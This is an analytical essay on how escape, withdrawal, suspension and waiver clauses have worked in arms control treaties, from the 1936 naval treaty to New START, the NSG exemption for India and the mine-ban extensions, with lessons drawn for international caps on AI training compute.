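Japan left the next naval conference in January 1936. In March the United States, France and Britain, together with several British dominions and India, signed the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. It mainly limited the size and guns of individual ships, and no longer capped the total tonnage of each fleet. Until the end of 1942 no battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. The drafters wrote different exits for different circumstances:

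| Clause | Trigger | Procedure | What a party could then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | A party to the 1922 Washington naval treaty fails to accept a 14-inch limit on battleship guns by 1 April 1937 | None | Mount 16-inch guns |
| Article 24 | The party is at war and considers its naval defence materially affected | Prompt notice naming the obligations; the others consult | Suspend any or all obligations until a date agreed after the war |
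| Article 25 | A state outside the treaty authorises, builds or acquires a ship that breaks the limits | Notice with the extent and the reasons, consultation, three months' wait | Exceed the limits on size and guns for the rest of the treaty's term |
| Article 26 | Any other change that, in the party's opinion, materially affects its security | The same | Depart from its announced building programme for the current year |

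The gun clause in Article 4 set a condition for relaxing the limit that required no one's judgement. Not all the Washington powers accepted 14 inches in time, so the limit became 16 inches, as the text already specified. In 1937 the U.S. State Department noted that the lower limit had never taken effect.

Article 25 was stricter than Article 21, its 1930 predecessor. A party could invoke it only on the basis of a fact about a ship, whereas Article 21 had required only the party's opinion about its own security, and the party had to consult before departing from the limit. Once the three months had passed, however, the clause released every party, including those that had not given notice, and it had no procedure for restoring the old limit if the outsider scrapped its ship.

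### Escalation without proof, 1938

In February 1938 Britain, France and the United States asked Japan for information about the battleships it was building. In its note, Britain warned that without an answer it would have to assume Japan was exceeding the limits. Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, told the Commons on 14 February that Japan had refused two days earlier (Hansard, 1938). Japan was not a party to the treaty and was not obliged to answer. The Spectator's *Japan and Bigger Battleships* predicted that Britain and America would now build larger ships because of this assumption, and that Japan would then have to follow, whatever it had originally intended.

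None of the three governments could show that the trigger for Article 25 had been met. The American chargé d'affaires in London, Herschel Johnson, reported that France had been unable to ascertain whether Japan was building such ships. Cordell Hull (1938), the American secretary of state, admitted in a telegram on 8 March that there was "no completely convincing evidence". He thought Article 26 would be legally safer, though on its face it covered only a year's building programme. Within days Hull gave way and accepted Article 25, provided that the official reason was Japan's silence. His draft said this silence left the parties no choice but to accept the reports they had received.

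According to Johnson, the Japanese ambassador had asked the Foreign Office, on his own initiative, what assurances would make escalation unnecessary. British officials wanted a statement that Japan was not building beyond the limits and did not intend to, figures for its largest ships and guns, and warning of any change. They were willing not to publish the figures. But they preferred to escalate at once and use the three months for talks, and they expected little from Tokyo.

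Britain and the United States sent their notices around the start of April. Article 25 required a precise statement of the proposed departure, but Britain left the extent of its departure to be settled in the coming consultations, according to *Navy Strength*. In its notice, the United States also reserved the right to bigger guns. France said it did not intend to invoke the clause for the time being, according to The China Mail (1938).

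The reports about Japan were true. In November 1937 it had begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. The escalation was therefore justified, but the governments did not know the reports were true, and the same reasoning would have released them from the limit if Japan had been keeping quiet about a fleet of 35,000-ton ships.

OpenAI's competitor clause sets a similar test of fact by calling for rigorous confirmation of what a rival has done. In 1938 such a test stopped being an obstacle once the parties were willing to treat a refusal to answer as sufficient evidence. AI companies and governments have many reasons to keep their work secret, so a clause like this should specify what happens when the facts are unavailable.

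### A looser limit, or none?

When the consultations required by Article 25 opened on 12 April, the United States wanted no upper limit. Joseph Kennedy, its ambassador in London, reported the arguments for one. Lord Chatfield of the Admiralty said that any reasonable limit, even a high one, would be better than none. Britain also had separate naval agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union, and would have to declare its plans to them. The French feared that without a new limit the continental powers would start building bigger battleships, and perhaps bigger ships in the smaller classes too.

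In early May the Americans changed their position, and Hull offered 45,000 tons as the lowest limit the United States could accept, with guns staying at 16 inches. He explained in a later telegram that his government had agreed to a limit largely because of British arguments, and that if the others rejected 45,000 tons, each power would keep complete freedom. The other governments accepted. The treaty counted a month as thirty days, so the waiting period ended at about the time the three governments signed the new protocol on 30 June.

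The clause therefore raised the limit without abolishing it. According to Hansard, Duff Cooper, the first lord of the Admiralty, told the Commons that the new figure was higher than Britain had wanted. He said Britain would for the present build nothing above 40,000 tons and hoped the other European powers would do the same. Germany signed a matching protocol the same day. The Soviet Union followed in July, and Italy joined the main protocol in December, as UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938) records. By the end of the year, more states had accepted a limit on battleships than at the beginning, but the limit was nearly 29% higher.

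It is unclear how much the new limit restrained anyone. The government least willing to accept a limit had chosen the number after studying its own needs, and the next class of American battleships, the *Iowa* class, was a 45,000-ton design. Germany's *Bismarck*, begun in 1936, was declared at 35,000 tons but actually came to nearly 42,000, so the new limit covered a ship that had secretly broken the old one. The arrangement also didn't last long enough to test the limit. Britain suspended the treaty under Article 24 when war broke out on 3 September 1939, and the United States did the same on 2 October, as Hull (1939) informed the British.

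Still, the clause was better than the likely alternatives. The treaty had no withdrawal clause, and Hull had already warned that the United States might act alone if the talks dragged on. Without Article 25, the United States would have had to get the others to amend the treaty or else break it. Instead, it had to go through three months of argument, which changed its position.

The parties also kept exchanging information, so each could see how far the others had gone. Under Article 25, a party that escalated no longer had to wait four months between announcing a ship and laying its keel, but it still had to send the others the ship's particulars before work began.

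### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The nuclear powers' pause in testing rested on separate declarations by each government rather than on a text of this kind. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and called on the others to follow. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of negotiations on a permanent ban, which opened in Geneva on 31 October. He also offered to renew the suspension each year if the Soviet Union refrained from testing and the talks made progress. Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union resumed testing in the autumn and continued until early November, when the pause by all three began.

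The American declaration had an end date and conditions. In August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to resume nuclear testing unless the Western powers did so first, so its pledge was open-ended but depended on Western conduct. The parties had not agreed on how to verify the pause, what counted as a Western power, or how much notice a party should give before resuming tests.

The American suspension of nuclear testing, extended once, expired on 31 December 1959. Two days earlier, Eisenhower had said that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would announce its intention first. He did not say how much notice it would give. The United States continued to refrain from testing, but its only remaining commitment was to give warning.

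France had not joined the pause, and it exploded its first nuclear device in the Algerian desert on 13 February 1960. It conducted three more atmospheric tests by April 1961. The Soviet government complained that France, a NATO member, was testing on behalf of the West while the other two Western powers claimed to be holding back. The wording of the 1959 Soviet pledge arguably supported this complaint.

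On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded the first device on 1 September. More than 50 tests followed in about two months, including the largest explosion ever set off, at roughly 50 megatons. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union must have been preparing while its diplomats were negotiating in Geneva. The United States resumed underground testing on 15 September and large atmospheric tests the following April.

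It is hard to say what rule the Soviet Union broke when it resumed testing, though Westerners widely regarded the decision as a betrayal. The United States had declared itself free to test twenty months earlier, and the French tests had arguably released the Soviet Union from its conditional promise.

The pause had no exit terms, yet none of the three powers tested for nearly three years, which is some evidence against the idea that such limits soon erode. It lasted twenty months after Eisenhower's statement and more than eighteen after the first French test. Presumably each power expected the others to resume if it did, and none wanted to be blamed. But the absence of terms made the end sudden. The side that had prepared in secret gained several months, and no procedure required it to explain itself or to consider a smaller step, such as testing only underground. In 1963 the three governments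 agreed to a treaty that banned all tests except underground ones and allowed withdrawal on three months' notice.

### Leaving because of "extraordinary events"

The 1963 clause became a model for later treaties. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, lets a state withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a ground that START and the MIRI draft later repeated. The state must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and describe the events. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted American and Soviet missile defences, used nearly the same words but required six months' notice. The withdrawing state judges for itself whether the events are extraordinary. Other parties can object, but the clause gives them no vote and does not send the dispute to a court.

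North Korea gave notice in March 1993, during a dispute with international inspectors, that it would withdraw from the NPT. In June, one day before the three-month notice period ended, it suspended the withdrawal after talks with the United States. In January 2003 it announced that the withdrawal was back in effect and needed only one more day of notice. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Finke cites the case to show that withdrawal clauses can themselves cause tension, since the United Nations does not accept this withdrawal as legitimate.

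A notice period is meant to give the other parties time to respond. A state that can suspend its notice with one day left and resume it later deprives them of that time. The drafters could have prevented this by adding that a suspended notice lapses.

The United States followed the ABM Treaty's withdrawal procedure. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, citing the risk of missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. Missile technology had been spreading for years, so its spread was hardly an "extraordinary event". President Putin called the decision a mistake but did not dispute the right to withdraw. Because the treaty had only two parties, the withdrawal ended the limit altogether, whereas the NPT still binds about 190 states. The day after the treaty ended, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START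 II, a separate treaty on warheads that had never entered into force.

Finke takes the comparison of notice periods from a 2010 paper by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau on withdrawal terms in international agreements. A notice period of four months falls at the 28th percentile of their 86 agreements, so the NPT's three months is short by general standards, although its stakes are far higher than those of most treaties.

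Finke and the MIRI draft chose such different periods because a departing state's need for speed conflicts with the other parties' need for time. Finke treats Koremenos and Nau's paper as a discussion of how withdrawal terms encourage states to join, and a government deciding whether to join will consider its own exit as well as other states'. Whether speed or time should take priority depends on how quickly a departing state could do what the treaty forbids, so a period's percentile is a poor guide.

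### Russia's suspension of New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections, data exchanges and notifications. It had the usual withdrawal clause, with three months' notice, but no clause allowing a party to suspend it.

In February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. He cited Western support for Ukraine and said that British and French weapons would have to be taken into account. Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits until the treaty expired. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and later withheld its own data and inspections in response. Russia accused the United States of violations, and a material breach would have justified suspension, but no neutral body ruled on the claim.

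In 1938 the naval powers raised their limit but kept telling one another what they built. In 2023 Russia said it would keep to the New START limits but ended the means of checking that it did. In January 2024 the State Department said it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2023. An unverified limit may still restrain the state that announces it, but it no longer reassures the other side, which was most of its purpose.

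Suspending New START also let Russia avoid choosing between full compliance and withdrawal. Withdrawal would have ended the treaty after three months and freed the United States as well. Suspension had no end date, and Russia could still say that it had not left the treaty. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same, a proposed exchange of declarations much like the one in 1958. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

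### What made a limit move and not vanish

| Limit | Who judged the grounds | Notice before acting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 tonnage caps | The party | Notice, but no waiting period | Exceeded by all three navies at the end of the term |
| 1936 battleship size | The party, on a stated fact | Three months, with consultation | Rose from 35,000 to 45,000 tons |
| 1936 battleship guns | Nobody; automatic | None | Stayed at 16 inches, since 14 never took effect |
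| Test moratorium | Each power | No agreed period | Vanished |
| NPT | The departing state | Three months | Remains for the others |
| ABM Treaty | The departing state | Six months | Vanished |
| New START | The suspending state, without a suspension clause | None | Lost its verification, then expired |

An objective trigger was of limited use when the facts behind it were hard to check. Article 25 had one and the parties applied it loosely, whereas the automatic gun clause worked because its trigger was a date and a set of signatures that anyone could check. Secret construction is much harder to establish, and so are most of the facts that would matter for AI, such as the size of a training run in a country that admits no inspectors.

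The difference that best fits these cases is whether the text provided for a new limit to replace the old one. The gun clause named a second figure. Article 25 required the parties to discuss one before any of them was released, with a deadline that gave them a reason to settle. The ABM Treaty gave the United States a choice between full compliance and withdrawal, and the moratorium included no agreed options. An escalator clause might not have saved the ABM Treaty, because Bush's administration wanted defences well beyond what the treaty allowed and had discussed changes with Russia before it left. But the clause would at least have made a higher limit the next thing to discuss.

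Notice helped only where the forbidden act was slow or easy to see. A battleship took years to build, so ninety days of talks did little harm to anyone. A nuclear test takes an instant, and a state can hide the preparations. The Soviet Union gave about a day's warning of a test series it had been planning for months. A large training run is more like a nuclear test than a battleship, since a big enough cluster can finish one within weeks. The notice period would have to come before training began and include access to the chips, or the other side would learn of the run when it was nearly over.

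These are only a few cases, and the naval one was easier because Britain, France and the United States did not fear each other in 1938. They wanted to match a fourth country, and each could accept a bigger ship in a friend's navy. The two nuclear superpowers were each other's main worry, as the United States and China would be under a compute cap, and three months of consultation probably would not have produced a figure such as 45,000 tons between them. The naval case is better evidence for agreements among allies, or for what two rivals might do when an outsider threatens both.

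## Arms control exemptions granted by joint decision

Some arms control rules bind dozens of states, which decide together whether to exempt a country. In 2008, nuclear exporters exempted India from a condition on nuclear trade. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have extended deadlines for destroying old weapons, and the parties to the Mine Ban Convention have extended deadlines for clearing minefields. Both conventions included rules for extensions from the start, but the exporters had no procedure for exempting a country when India's case came up.

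### The condition India could not meet

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is a voluntary association of states that coordinate their nuclear exports. It had 45 members in 2008 and acts by consensus, so any member can block a decision. It formed after India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, which used Canadian and American imports that India had promised to use only for peaceful purposes.

In 1992 the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) adopted a condition called full-scope safeguards. Safeguards are the inspections, remote monitoring and other measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. The condition allowed members to sell reactors, fuel and most other nuclear goods to a "non-nuclear-weapon state" only if it opened its whole nuclear industry to the IAEA. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) defines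 this category as every country that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967. India never signed the treaty and has nuclear weapons, but it falls into the category because it first tested one after that date. Since India kept part of its industry closed to inspectors, the condition effectively barred it from nuclear trade, as the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* explains.

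In July 2005 President George W. Bush promised Manmohan Singh, India's prime minister, that the United States would work to lift the restrictions if India took certain steps, especially giving the IAEA more access. In March 2006 Singh promised to put 14 of India's thermal power reactors under safeguards and leave eight outside. He also excluded two fast breeder reactors from safeguards. These reactors produce more material suited to bombs than they consume as fuel.

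The IAEA's board approved a safeguards agreement with India on 1 August 2008. Two weeks earlier Pakistan had complained that the board was about to vote without knowing which facilities the agreement covered, and India then circulated a list. Pakistan had more reason than most countries to worry about the deal, but it had no vote in the Nuclear Suppliers Group because it was not a member.

### Two meetings in Vienna

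On 6 August the United States proposed an exemption with no conditions, which India called "clean". When the NSG met on 21 and 22 August, several members reportedly offered more than 50 amendments on the first day, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal Reaches NSG Brink*. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland raised the most serious objections. The meeting ended without a decision, and the group published only one sentence about it.

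The objectors wanted four main conditions:

- Trade would end automatically if India tested another nuclear weapon.
- Members would not supply technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, which can produce material for bombs as well as reactor fuel.
- India would have to negotiate an additional protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA wider powers to investigate.
- The group would periodically review whether India still deserved the exemption.

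India objected most strongly to the condition on testing. At the second meeting, which began on 4 September and overran into a third day, India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, offered a public statement instead. He repeated that India would keep to its voluntary moratorium on tests and negotiate an additional protocol. According to Pacific Forum (2019), the chief American negotiator, John Rood, credited this statement with moving the talks forward. When the second day's talks ended at 2.30 in the morning, the main remaining dispute was whether the text should end cooperation automatically after a test.

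The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the exemption by consensus later on 6 September (*NSG Public Statement*, 2008). Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, had been telephoning foreign officials throughout the talks. In *WaPo's non-news on ENR at NSG*, the Indian journalist Varadarajan (2008) quotes a European diplomat who said his government had joined the consensus "very reluctantly" after pressure at the highest levels. Lewis (2008), an arms control analyst, wrote that China had apparently tried to block the exemption behind the scenes and that Bush had to intervene with President Hu Jintao. The talks were confidential, so accounts of who held out and why are second-hand.

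Even when each of 45 states has a veto, a powerful state can lobby the few holdouts one at a time. Pacific Forum reports that only Austria and Ireland were still refusing by the last day, though the Arms Control Association also lists New Zealand. A small government may find it hard to be the only one blocking something that Washington badly wants.

### What the objectors got

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2008) sent its decision to the IAEA for circulation. The decision exempts sales to India's inspected civilian facilities from the group's guidelines on full-scope safeguards. The other guidelines continue to apply.

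| Condition sought | Result |
|---|---|
| Trade ends if India tests | Dropped; any member may call a meeting if it thinks circumstances require one |
| No enrichment or reprocessing technology | Dropped; an older guideline asking members for restraint still applies |
| Additional protocol | Listed among commitments that members "have taken note of" |
| Periodic review of India's eligibility | Dropped; members notify one another of approved transfers at each plenary meeting |

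The objectors also partly succeeded in limiting India's influence on the rules. Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) reports that an earlier draft provided for India's "participation" in changes to the guidelines, which the final text reduced to "consultations".

Several governments tried to add the missing conditions in their own statements. New Zealand declared that it expected the exemption to become "null and void" if India tested, and Japan and Ireland took similar positions. Some suppliers gave informal assurances that they did not currently intend to sell India enrichment or reprocessing technology. Several countries wanted the chairman to put this on record, but others resisted. According to Varadarajan, the assurances are recorded in national statements in the group's internal records. These statements show what some members understood, but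 they do not oblige the others to act on it.

Until the group granted the exemption on 6 September 2008, the consensus rule let any member block it. The exemption has no end date, so stopping trade with India would take a new decision, which, as the Arms Control Association points out, any single member could also block. The rule therefore now protects any member with reactors to sell. If the exemption had lasted five years, its opponents could have blocked its renewal in 2013.

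American law requires US nuclear trade with India to stop after an Indian nuclear test unless the president intervenes, which is stricter than the NSG's decision. This made the timing awkward for Congress, which still had to approve the American agreement with India while French and Russian companies prepared to sell. The Hyde Act of 2006 required Congress to wait 30 continuous days before voting. Bush submitted the agreement on 10 September, the House approved it on 27 September and the Senate on 1 October. The NSG had released all its members at once, which set them competing to sell to India, and Congress responded by skipping its own waiting period.

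### Did the exemption weaken the rule?

Critics often point to China's reactor sales to Pakistan, which is also outside the NPT and keeps part of its nuclear industry closed to inspectors. In October 2008, a few weeks after the exemption, Pakistan announced that China would build two more reactors at Chashma, where one was already running and another was under construction. China built them, and later supplied two larger ones near Karachi, without asking the NSG for an exemption. It argued that the Chashma sales fell under an agreement it had made with Pakistan before joining the group in 2004. The United States disputed this.

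The timing fits the critics' claim, but China's legal argument does not rely on India's exemption. The guidelines already exempted contracts signed before a member joined the group, and China might have sold the reactors anyway. India's exemption probably did make it harder for others to object, because they had just waived the same condition for Pakistan's rival. It remains unknown whether stronger objections would have stopped China.

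India applied to join the NSG in 2016, but the members failed to agree at their meeting in Seoul that June. China insisted that members should belong to the NPT. The exemption had therefore not led the group to give up its other rules for India, which is evidence against a general weakening of those rules. However, rivalry between India and China may explain the outcome better than loyalty to the rules.

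The group also restored one of the conditions it had dropped. In 2008 its members were already negotiating general criteria for exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology, one of which would exclude countries outside the NPT. American officials used the expected rule to persuade other members not to insist on a special ban for India. The members adopted new criteria in 2011, and India's media and opposition parties called the change a reversal of the exemption, according to World Politics Review's *NSG's India Waiver Highlights Flawed U.S. Approach*. India could not block the change because it was not a member.

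Supporters defend the exemption mainly because it opened more Indian reactors to inspection. Six of the 14 reactors on India's list already had safeguards under older agreements, so the deal added eight, which was a real gain. India had placed all 14 under safeguards by the end of 2014, and has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. The defence is weaker if the alternative was an exemption with conditions, which might have brought the same inspections and ended trade after a test. However, nobody knows whether India would have accepted those conditions.

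The Arms Control Association argued at the time that imported fuel would free India's limited domestic uranium for bombs. Suppose a country mines 400 tonnes of uranium a year and its civilian reactors use 300, leaving 100 for weapons. If it imports the 300 tonnes, it can use all 400 for weapons without diverting any of the imports, and inspectors at the civilian reactors will find nothing wrong. More inspection of civilian reactors therefore need not mean less material for bombs, though this example does not show how much of the extra uranium India used for weapons.

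### Chemical weapons and a limit on extensions

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force on 29 April 1997 and gave its original parties ten years to destroy their stockpiles. Its drafters expected some to be late. The Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces the rules they wrote for the most dangerous category of weapons:

- A party must destroy 1% of its stock within three years, 20% within five, 45% within seven and all of it within ten. An extension of one of the earlier deadlines does not move the next.
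- A party that expects to miss the final deadline must apply at least a year ahead. It must give its reasons, the extra time it wants and a detailed plan.
- The Executive Council, made up of 41 states, makes a recommendation, and the Conference of all the parties decides.
- The extension must be the minimum necessary, come with conditions, and in no case run past 15 years from the convention's entry into force.
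- During the extension, the party reports to the Council every 90 days, and any other party can request the information.

In December 2006 the Conference extended South Korea's deadline to the end of 2008, India's to April 2009, and those of Russia and the United States to 29 April 2012, the last date the convention allowed. South Korea and India both finished early. The extensions came with conditions. For example, *Request by a State Party for an Extension of the Final Deadline* (2006), a document of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, set an end date and reporting duties for South Korea, identified in the text only as "a State Party". The Arms Control Association reported that Russia and the United States also had to accept visits from members of the Executive Council.

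It was doubtful from the start that the two largest extensions would be long enough. In April 2006 the American ambassador, Eric Javits, applied for the latest date the convention permitted, but told delegates that the United States did not expect to finish by then, based on the army's projections, according to DefenceTalk's *United States Seeks Extension for Chemical Weapons Destruction*. The parties therefore could not grant the "minimum necessary" time, which was longer than the convention permitted.

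### After the missed deadline

By the end of 2011, Russia had destroyed about 60% of its 40,000 tons of chemical weapons and the United States about 90% of its 28,000 tons. Libya was also late, because a heating unit broke down and sanctions and civil war delayed the repair. These figures come from Asada (2014), *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

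Article XII of the convention lets the Conference restrict the rights of a party that fails to comply, but according to Asada the Executive Council did not think using it was viable. The Conference instead adopted the OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), which confirmed that no further extension was possible and that the duty to destroy the weapons continued. A state that missed the deadline had to finish "in the shortest time possible", submit a plan with a completion date and report at every regular session of the Council. The head of the OPCW would report separately, using information from the organisation's inspectors. The Conference would review progress each year, and delegations would visit the destruction sites.

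The vote was 101 to 1. Iran voted against because it wanted the Conference to recognise the delay as non-compliance, report it to the United Nations and set a short, definite time limit. The Arms Control Association's *Accord Reached on CWC's 2012 Deadline* notes that the decision did not describe the late states as violating the convention. Iran's quarrel with Washington over its nuclear programme may explain its vote, but its legal point was sound. Koplow's American law article *Train Wreck* also called the delay a "blatant transgression" of one of the convention's most fundamental provisions.

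The decision was closer to a tolerated breach than to a waiver, because the parties had no power under the convention to excuse the delay and did not claim to. Most breaches that states tolerate go unacknowledged, but this one had a public record, a plan and independent reports, and the decision left the original deadline in the text. Asada classes the decision as an informal procedure for dealing with non-compliance.

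The states that missed the deadline kept changing their own completion dates. Horner (2015) reported in *Russia Extends Chemical Arms Timetable* that Russia had postponed its planned completion by five years, to the end of 2020. Russia then finished early, in September 2017, having destroyed 39,967 metric tons (OPCW, 2017). The United States destroyed its last declared weapon on 7 July 2023, more than 11 years after the deadline but ahead of the 30 September date it had promised. OPCW (2023) put the total destroyed under the convention at more than 72,000 metric tons.

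Reporting probably helped, though the governments also had little reason to keep their chemical weapons. The stocks were old and dangerous to store, and the delays came largely from the difficulty of destroying them safely. Neither country gained much over the other by being late. But a state that trains a larger AI model than a treaty allows may gain a great deal, so it might file every report and still refuse to stop. Inspectors could also measure what remained in a chemical depot, whereas copies of a trained model are easy to hide.

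The wider ban has had worse problems than late destruction. When the United States finished destroying its stockpile, President Biden called on Russia and Syria to admit to undeclared chemical weapons programmes, AFP (2023) reported. The extensions covered only declared stocks, so they did not permit such programmes or provide a way to find them.

### Mine clearance and repeated extensions

The Mine Ban Convention, also called the Ottawa Convention, has been in force since 1999. Article 5 gives each party ten years from the date it joins to clear the anti-personnel mines in areas it controls. A party that cannot finish may ask for up to ten more years. Its request must give reasons and describe the humanitarian and environmental effects of delay. The other parties decide by a majority of those voting. They may renew an extension, and the convention sets no limit on the total time.

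The convention leaves fairly open how requests are examined, so the parties developed a process. The Committee on Article 5 Implementation, made up of four states, publishes each request, notifies all the parties and prepares an analysis. Yemen's request followed the normal course. On 28 March 2019, Yemen applied to extend its deadline of 1 March 2020. By 9 April the committee had written to outside specialists, including the HALO Trust, a mine clearance charity. It followed up in June, and the parties met in November.

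Late requests get less scrutiny. On 11 November 2019, more than seven months after the 31 March due date, Eritrea applied to extend a deadline that fell the following February. The Committee on Article 5 Implementation (2019) had no time for a full analysis and offered only observations. If the same due date applied in 2025, seven of that year's twelve requests were late, based on the filing dates the Committee lists, some by only a few days.

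The parties can also grant a short extension while they wait for better information. Mauritania received 13 months, until January 2022, solely to survey its mined areas and draw up a proper plan, so it had to return with evidence before it could have more time. The Committee on Article 5 Implementation recorded that Mauritania promised a fuller request by 31 March 2021 and submitted one on 1 June.

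But a state can receive several extensions. In December 2025 the parties gave Cambodia, whose first mine-clearance deadline was in January 2010, a third extension to the end of 2030, according to AKP's *Cambodia's Third Extension Request to Complete Anti-Personnel Mine Clearance Approved* (2025). In *Clear mines*, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) calls the number of extensions alarmingly large and thinks several states would not have needed one if they had started earlier or worked more efficiently.

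That criticism does not mean the process has failed. Some countries have very heavy contamination, little money or continuing wars, and refusing them more time would not get any land cleared. The people most at risk from delay also usually live in the country that asks for it, so its government has a reason to finish apart from the convention. By contrast, much of the risk from India's exemption fell on Pakistan, and much of the risk from waiving a compute cap would likewise fall on third parties.

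The same convention has a stricter rule for stockpiled mines. A party must destroy them within four years and cannot request an extension. Greece missed its deadline in 2008 and Ukraine in 2010, and both were still in breach in late 2025, according to Anadolu. By then, Greece had destroyed more than 81,000 mines in five months and sent more than 260,000 to Croatia. The ban on extensions did not bring either country into compliance, but it kept the other parties from approving the delay.

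### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine joined the Mine Ban Convention in 2006. Russia has never joined, and has used anti-personnel mines on a large scale since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Article 20 of the convention lets a party leave on six months' notice, but a party at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over. In 2025 five other European states, all at peace, announced their withdrawal. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on Ukraine's withdrawal on 29 June, but under Article 20 it could not take effect during the war.

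On 15 July Ukraine's parliament voted to suspend the Mine Ban Treaty, with 299 votes in favour and 226 needed. The suspension was to last until Russia's aggression had completely stopped, according to Babel's *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention*. Ukraine's notice to the United Nations was dated 21 July but applied from 17 July. It cited the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties without naming an article or giving reasons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025).

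The Mine Ban Convention has no suspension clause, so Ukraine had to rely on general treaty law. Norwegian People's Aid's *Ukraine remains bound by its obligations under the Anti-personnel Mine Ban Convention* reports that Ukraine invoked a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. This argument looks weak because Article 62 excludes changes that the parties foresaw, and the drafters plainly foresaw war, since they prohibited mines "under any circumstances" and restricted withdrawal during fighting. According to China Daily (2025), Ukrainian officials also pointed to the "asymmetric conditions" created by Russia's absence from the convention, but Russia was already absent when Ukraine joined.

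Ukraine's position is stronger morally than legally. The Mine Ban Treaty allowed states that feared a Russian attack to leave, but did not allow Ukraine to leave while it was under attack. Still, a ban that lapsed during war would give civilians little protection, because that is when armies lay mines. Dropping the ban for a country with an especially sympathetic case would also make it easier for later governments with weaker cases to escape it, as campaigners argued in PAX's *Joint statement on Ukraine's unlawful suspension of the Mine Ban Treaty*.

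Several governments that support Ukraine in the war still objected. Responsible Statecraft lists Austria, Australia, Belgium, Colombia, France, Ireland, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom among those that sent the UN Secretary-General objections or other signs of opposition. Switzerland acknowledged the difficult context and condemned Russia's use of mines. If a state objects, Article 65 of the Vienna Convention requires the states concerned to seek a peaceful settlement.

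In December 2025 the parties to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention rejected Ukraine's suspension at their annual meeting and reaffirmed that the obligations apply at all times, including during armed conflict, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *Ukraine's suspension not allowed under the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*. The meeting could not make Ukraine comply, but a later government that wants to suspend the convention will have to explain why the 2025 decision should not apply to it. New START had no wider membership to reject Russia's suspension, and that dispute stayed between Moscow and Washington.

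### What the joint decisions had in common

| | India's exemption | Chemical weapons extensions | Mine clearance extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | India's voluntary commitments and energy needs | Detailed reasons and a destruction plan | Reasons, a plan and the humanitarian effects of delay |
| Review before the decision | Confidential talks among members | Executive Council | Committee, usually with outside experts |
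| Decision | Consensus | Conference of the parties | Majority of parties voting |
| Duration | No end date | At most five years; later delays had no fixed limit | Up to ten years, renewable |
| Checks afterwards | Notice of transfers; consultation on request | Reports every 90 days and inspection | New request before any renewal |
| The general rule afterwards | Still in the guidelines, though China supplied Pakistan | All declared stocks destroyed, some over 11 years late | Still in force, with many countries behind schedule |

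The general rule survived in each case, so a joint exception does not automatically destroy the rule. The damage is clearest for the NSG's rule, but the claim that the exemption caused it rests mostly on China's sales to Pakistan, which have another explanation. The NSG exemption opened a trade that India and its suppliers wanted to continue indefinitely, while the states that were late in meeting their obligations under the two conventions were still working toward the goal they had accepted. The NSG exemption is therefore a closer parallel to a waiver for a large AI training run, whose owner would want to keep and use the model.

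Requiring more states to consent did not protect the rules better. The NSG needed the agreement of all 45 members and produced the loosest exception, while the Conference on chemical weapons outvoted Iran and imposed years of reporting. Unanimity lets any member block an exception, but once one is granted, it also lets any beneficiary block its removal. The two conventions had also settled what an applicant must show, and for how long it could be excused, before anyone knew which countries would ask. In Vienna, the NSG's members argued about both questions with India's application already before them and the United States pressing for an answer.

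## What happens when officials may grant waivers

Exemptions from arms control treaties are rare and take months of talks. Inside a government, one official can often grant a waiver alone, and some do so every year, so there are enough waivers to count. Officials with this power seem to use it freely, but the number of waivers is a poor measure of how far a rule has weakened.

### Forty waivers for one embassy

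In October 1995 Congress voted to move the American embassy in Israel from Tel Aviv to Jerusalem, by 93 to 5 in the Senate and 374 to 37 in the House (Jewish Virtual Library, *Jerusalem Embassy Relocation Act*). Israelis and Palestinians both claim the city, and presidents had left its status to negotiation. The *Jerusalem Embassy Act of 1995* stated that the embassy "should" open there by 31 May 1999. Until the embassy opened, the State Department could commit no more than half of its yearly money for buildings abroad.

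The president could suspend this penalty for six months at a time if he determined that doing so was "necessary to protect the national security interests of the United States". He had to report to Congress beforehand, explaining which interests the penalty affected and how. He could renew the suspension on the same terms as often as he liked.

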